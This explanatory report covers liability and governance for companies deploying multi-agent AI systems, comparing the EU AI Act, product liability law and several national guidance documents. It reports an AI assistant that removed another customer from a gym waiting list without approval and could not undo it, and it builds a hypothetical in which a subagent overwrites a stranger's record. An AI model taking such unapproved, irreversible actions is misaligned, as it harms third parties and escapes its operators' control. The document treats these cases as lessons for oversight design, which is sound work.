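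A customer harmed by an agent will usually seek compensation first from the company that deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website chatbot, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts and didn't involve an agent with tools, but its reasoning would apply at least as well to such an agent.

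The contract largely determines whether the deployer can recover its loss from a supplier, and software contracts often cap the supplier's liability. IMDA advises companies to settle security, performance and data protection duties in the contract, and to ask suppliers for separate agent identities and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the company should consider a different product or give the agent less access.

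The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer for certain kinds of harm, but companies can't use it to recover business losses. If a defective agent ordered too few hinges, the folding-chair company would therefore have to rely on its contracts. California's suit against OpenAI may clarify what developers owe the public, but it concerns a developer's own tests.

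Reid and colleagues recommend that companies give each agent a named owner and assign responsibility to roles in advance. This is sensible because even the best methods for tracing a failure to an agent often identify the wrong one. PwC Singapore, for example, has a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. According to IMDA, one person is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team maintains the agents, and the people who use the drafts must check them.

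### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, regardless of how many agents are involved. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and decisions about people's access to credit. Answering a sales manager's question about returns is unlikely to count as high-risk. Credit memos like the ones DBS drafts would not count either, because they concern large companies and the Act's credit category covers individuals.

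Article 26 sets out the main duties for deployers of high-risk systems. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months
- inform workers before using such a system in the workplace
- suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if the system presents a serious risk

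Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that builds its own multi-agent system for a high-risk use will usually count as its provider as well as its deployer, and so take on heavier duties, including risk management and technical documentation.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act's bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, already apply to deployers.

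### One test case: a changed customer record

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and couldn't reverse the change.

Suppose something similar happens at the folding-chair company. A customer asks it to merge two accounts, and the orchestrator passes the job to a subagent. The subagent merges the wrong accounts and overwrites another customer's address. The subagent's credentials allow the change, and the log shows only that a shared service account made it.

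| Source | Legal force | Before the change | Record | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Voluntary | A person approves it if it is high-impact | Grant chain and log of exchanges between agents | Whoever the company's policy names |
| Reid and colleagues | None, a commissioned report | The system checks authority again at the moment of action | Every step, with an ID for each running agent | The agent's named owner |
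| IMDA | Voluntary | A person approves it if the data is sensitive | The delegation, and for whom the agent acted | The deployer and the people who oversee the agent |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Instructions set the task's limits, and software enforces the policy | Evidence about the incident | The operator coordinates with those affected and notifies the government |
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027, if the use is high-risk | A competent person oversees the system | Automatic logs, for at least six months | The deployer for its use, the provider for the design |

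The company would not meet any of the three documents at the top of the table, because it can't show which agent acted or on whose authority. It may also have broken the GDPR, the EU data protection law already in force, which requires a company to keep personal data accurate and be able to show that it complies. If a security failure let the subagent alter the stranger's data, the company may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach.

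It is less clear whether the customer's request counted as approval. The customer approved a merger, but not of those two accounts. The joint guidance leaves system designers to decide which actions need a person's approval, and doesn't explain how specific the approval must be. It also sets no minimum period for keeping logs and doesn't divide liability between the deployer and its suppliers.

IMDA and the Australian report by Reid and colleagues differ slightly on ownership. IMDA would let a company tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department, while the Australian report calls for a named owner. If a company ties a subagent only to its orchestrator, it needs to make sure a person answers for the orchestrator.

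The US agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. A merger caused by the orchestrator's mistake could qualify if it were serious enough, but one caused by text an attacker had injected would not. The company would need to know the cause before it could classify the event, and it might never find out if the log shows only a shared account.

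### Can written policy govern software that acts in real time?

A common objection is that agents act in seconds, while policies depend on slower human decisions. A rule that a person must approve changes to sensitive data does not stop a subagent whose credentials allow the change. The official documents partly support this objection. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can spread faster than a person can intervene, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale.

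NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies write a policy for defined scenarios and have software enforce it. The joint guidance calls for a central service that checks identity and authority on each request, and IMDA prefers blocking a tool to telling the agent not to use it. MSD is building this kind of enforcement into its AI gateway before it allows its most autonomous agents. In the test case, the gateway could block any account merger that lacks an approval naming both accounts. Muruaga's experiments suggest that these checks would add negligible delay.

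This reply is convincing for rules that a program can check, but somebody has to foresee an action before writing a rule about it. Reid and colleagues note that risk assessors can't list everything a general-purpose agent might do. As a result, many such systems never get past the experimental stage, and companies often get the rest approved by restricting them to a narrow set of actions.

People still have to apply rules that require judgement, such as a rule that refunds must be fair. For these, Reid and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests each person reviews and planting known mistakes among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. If requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.
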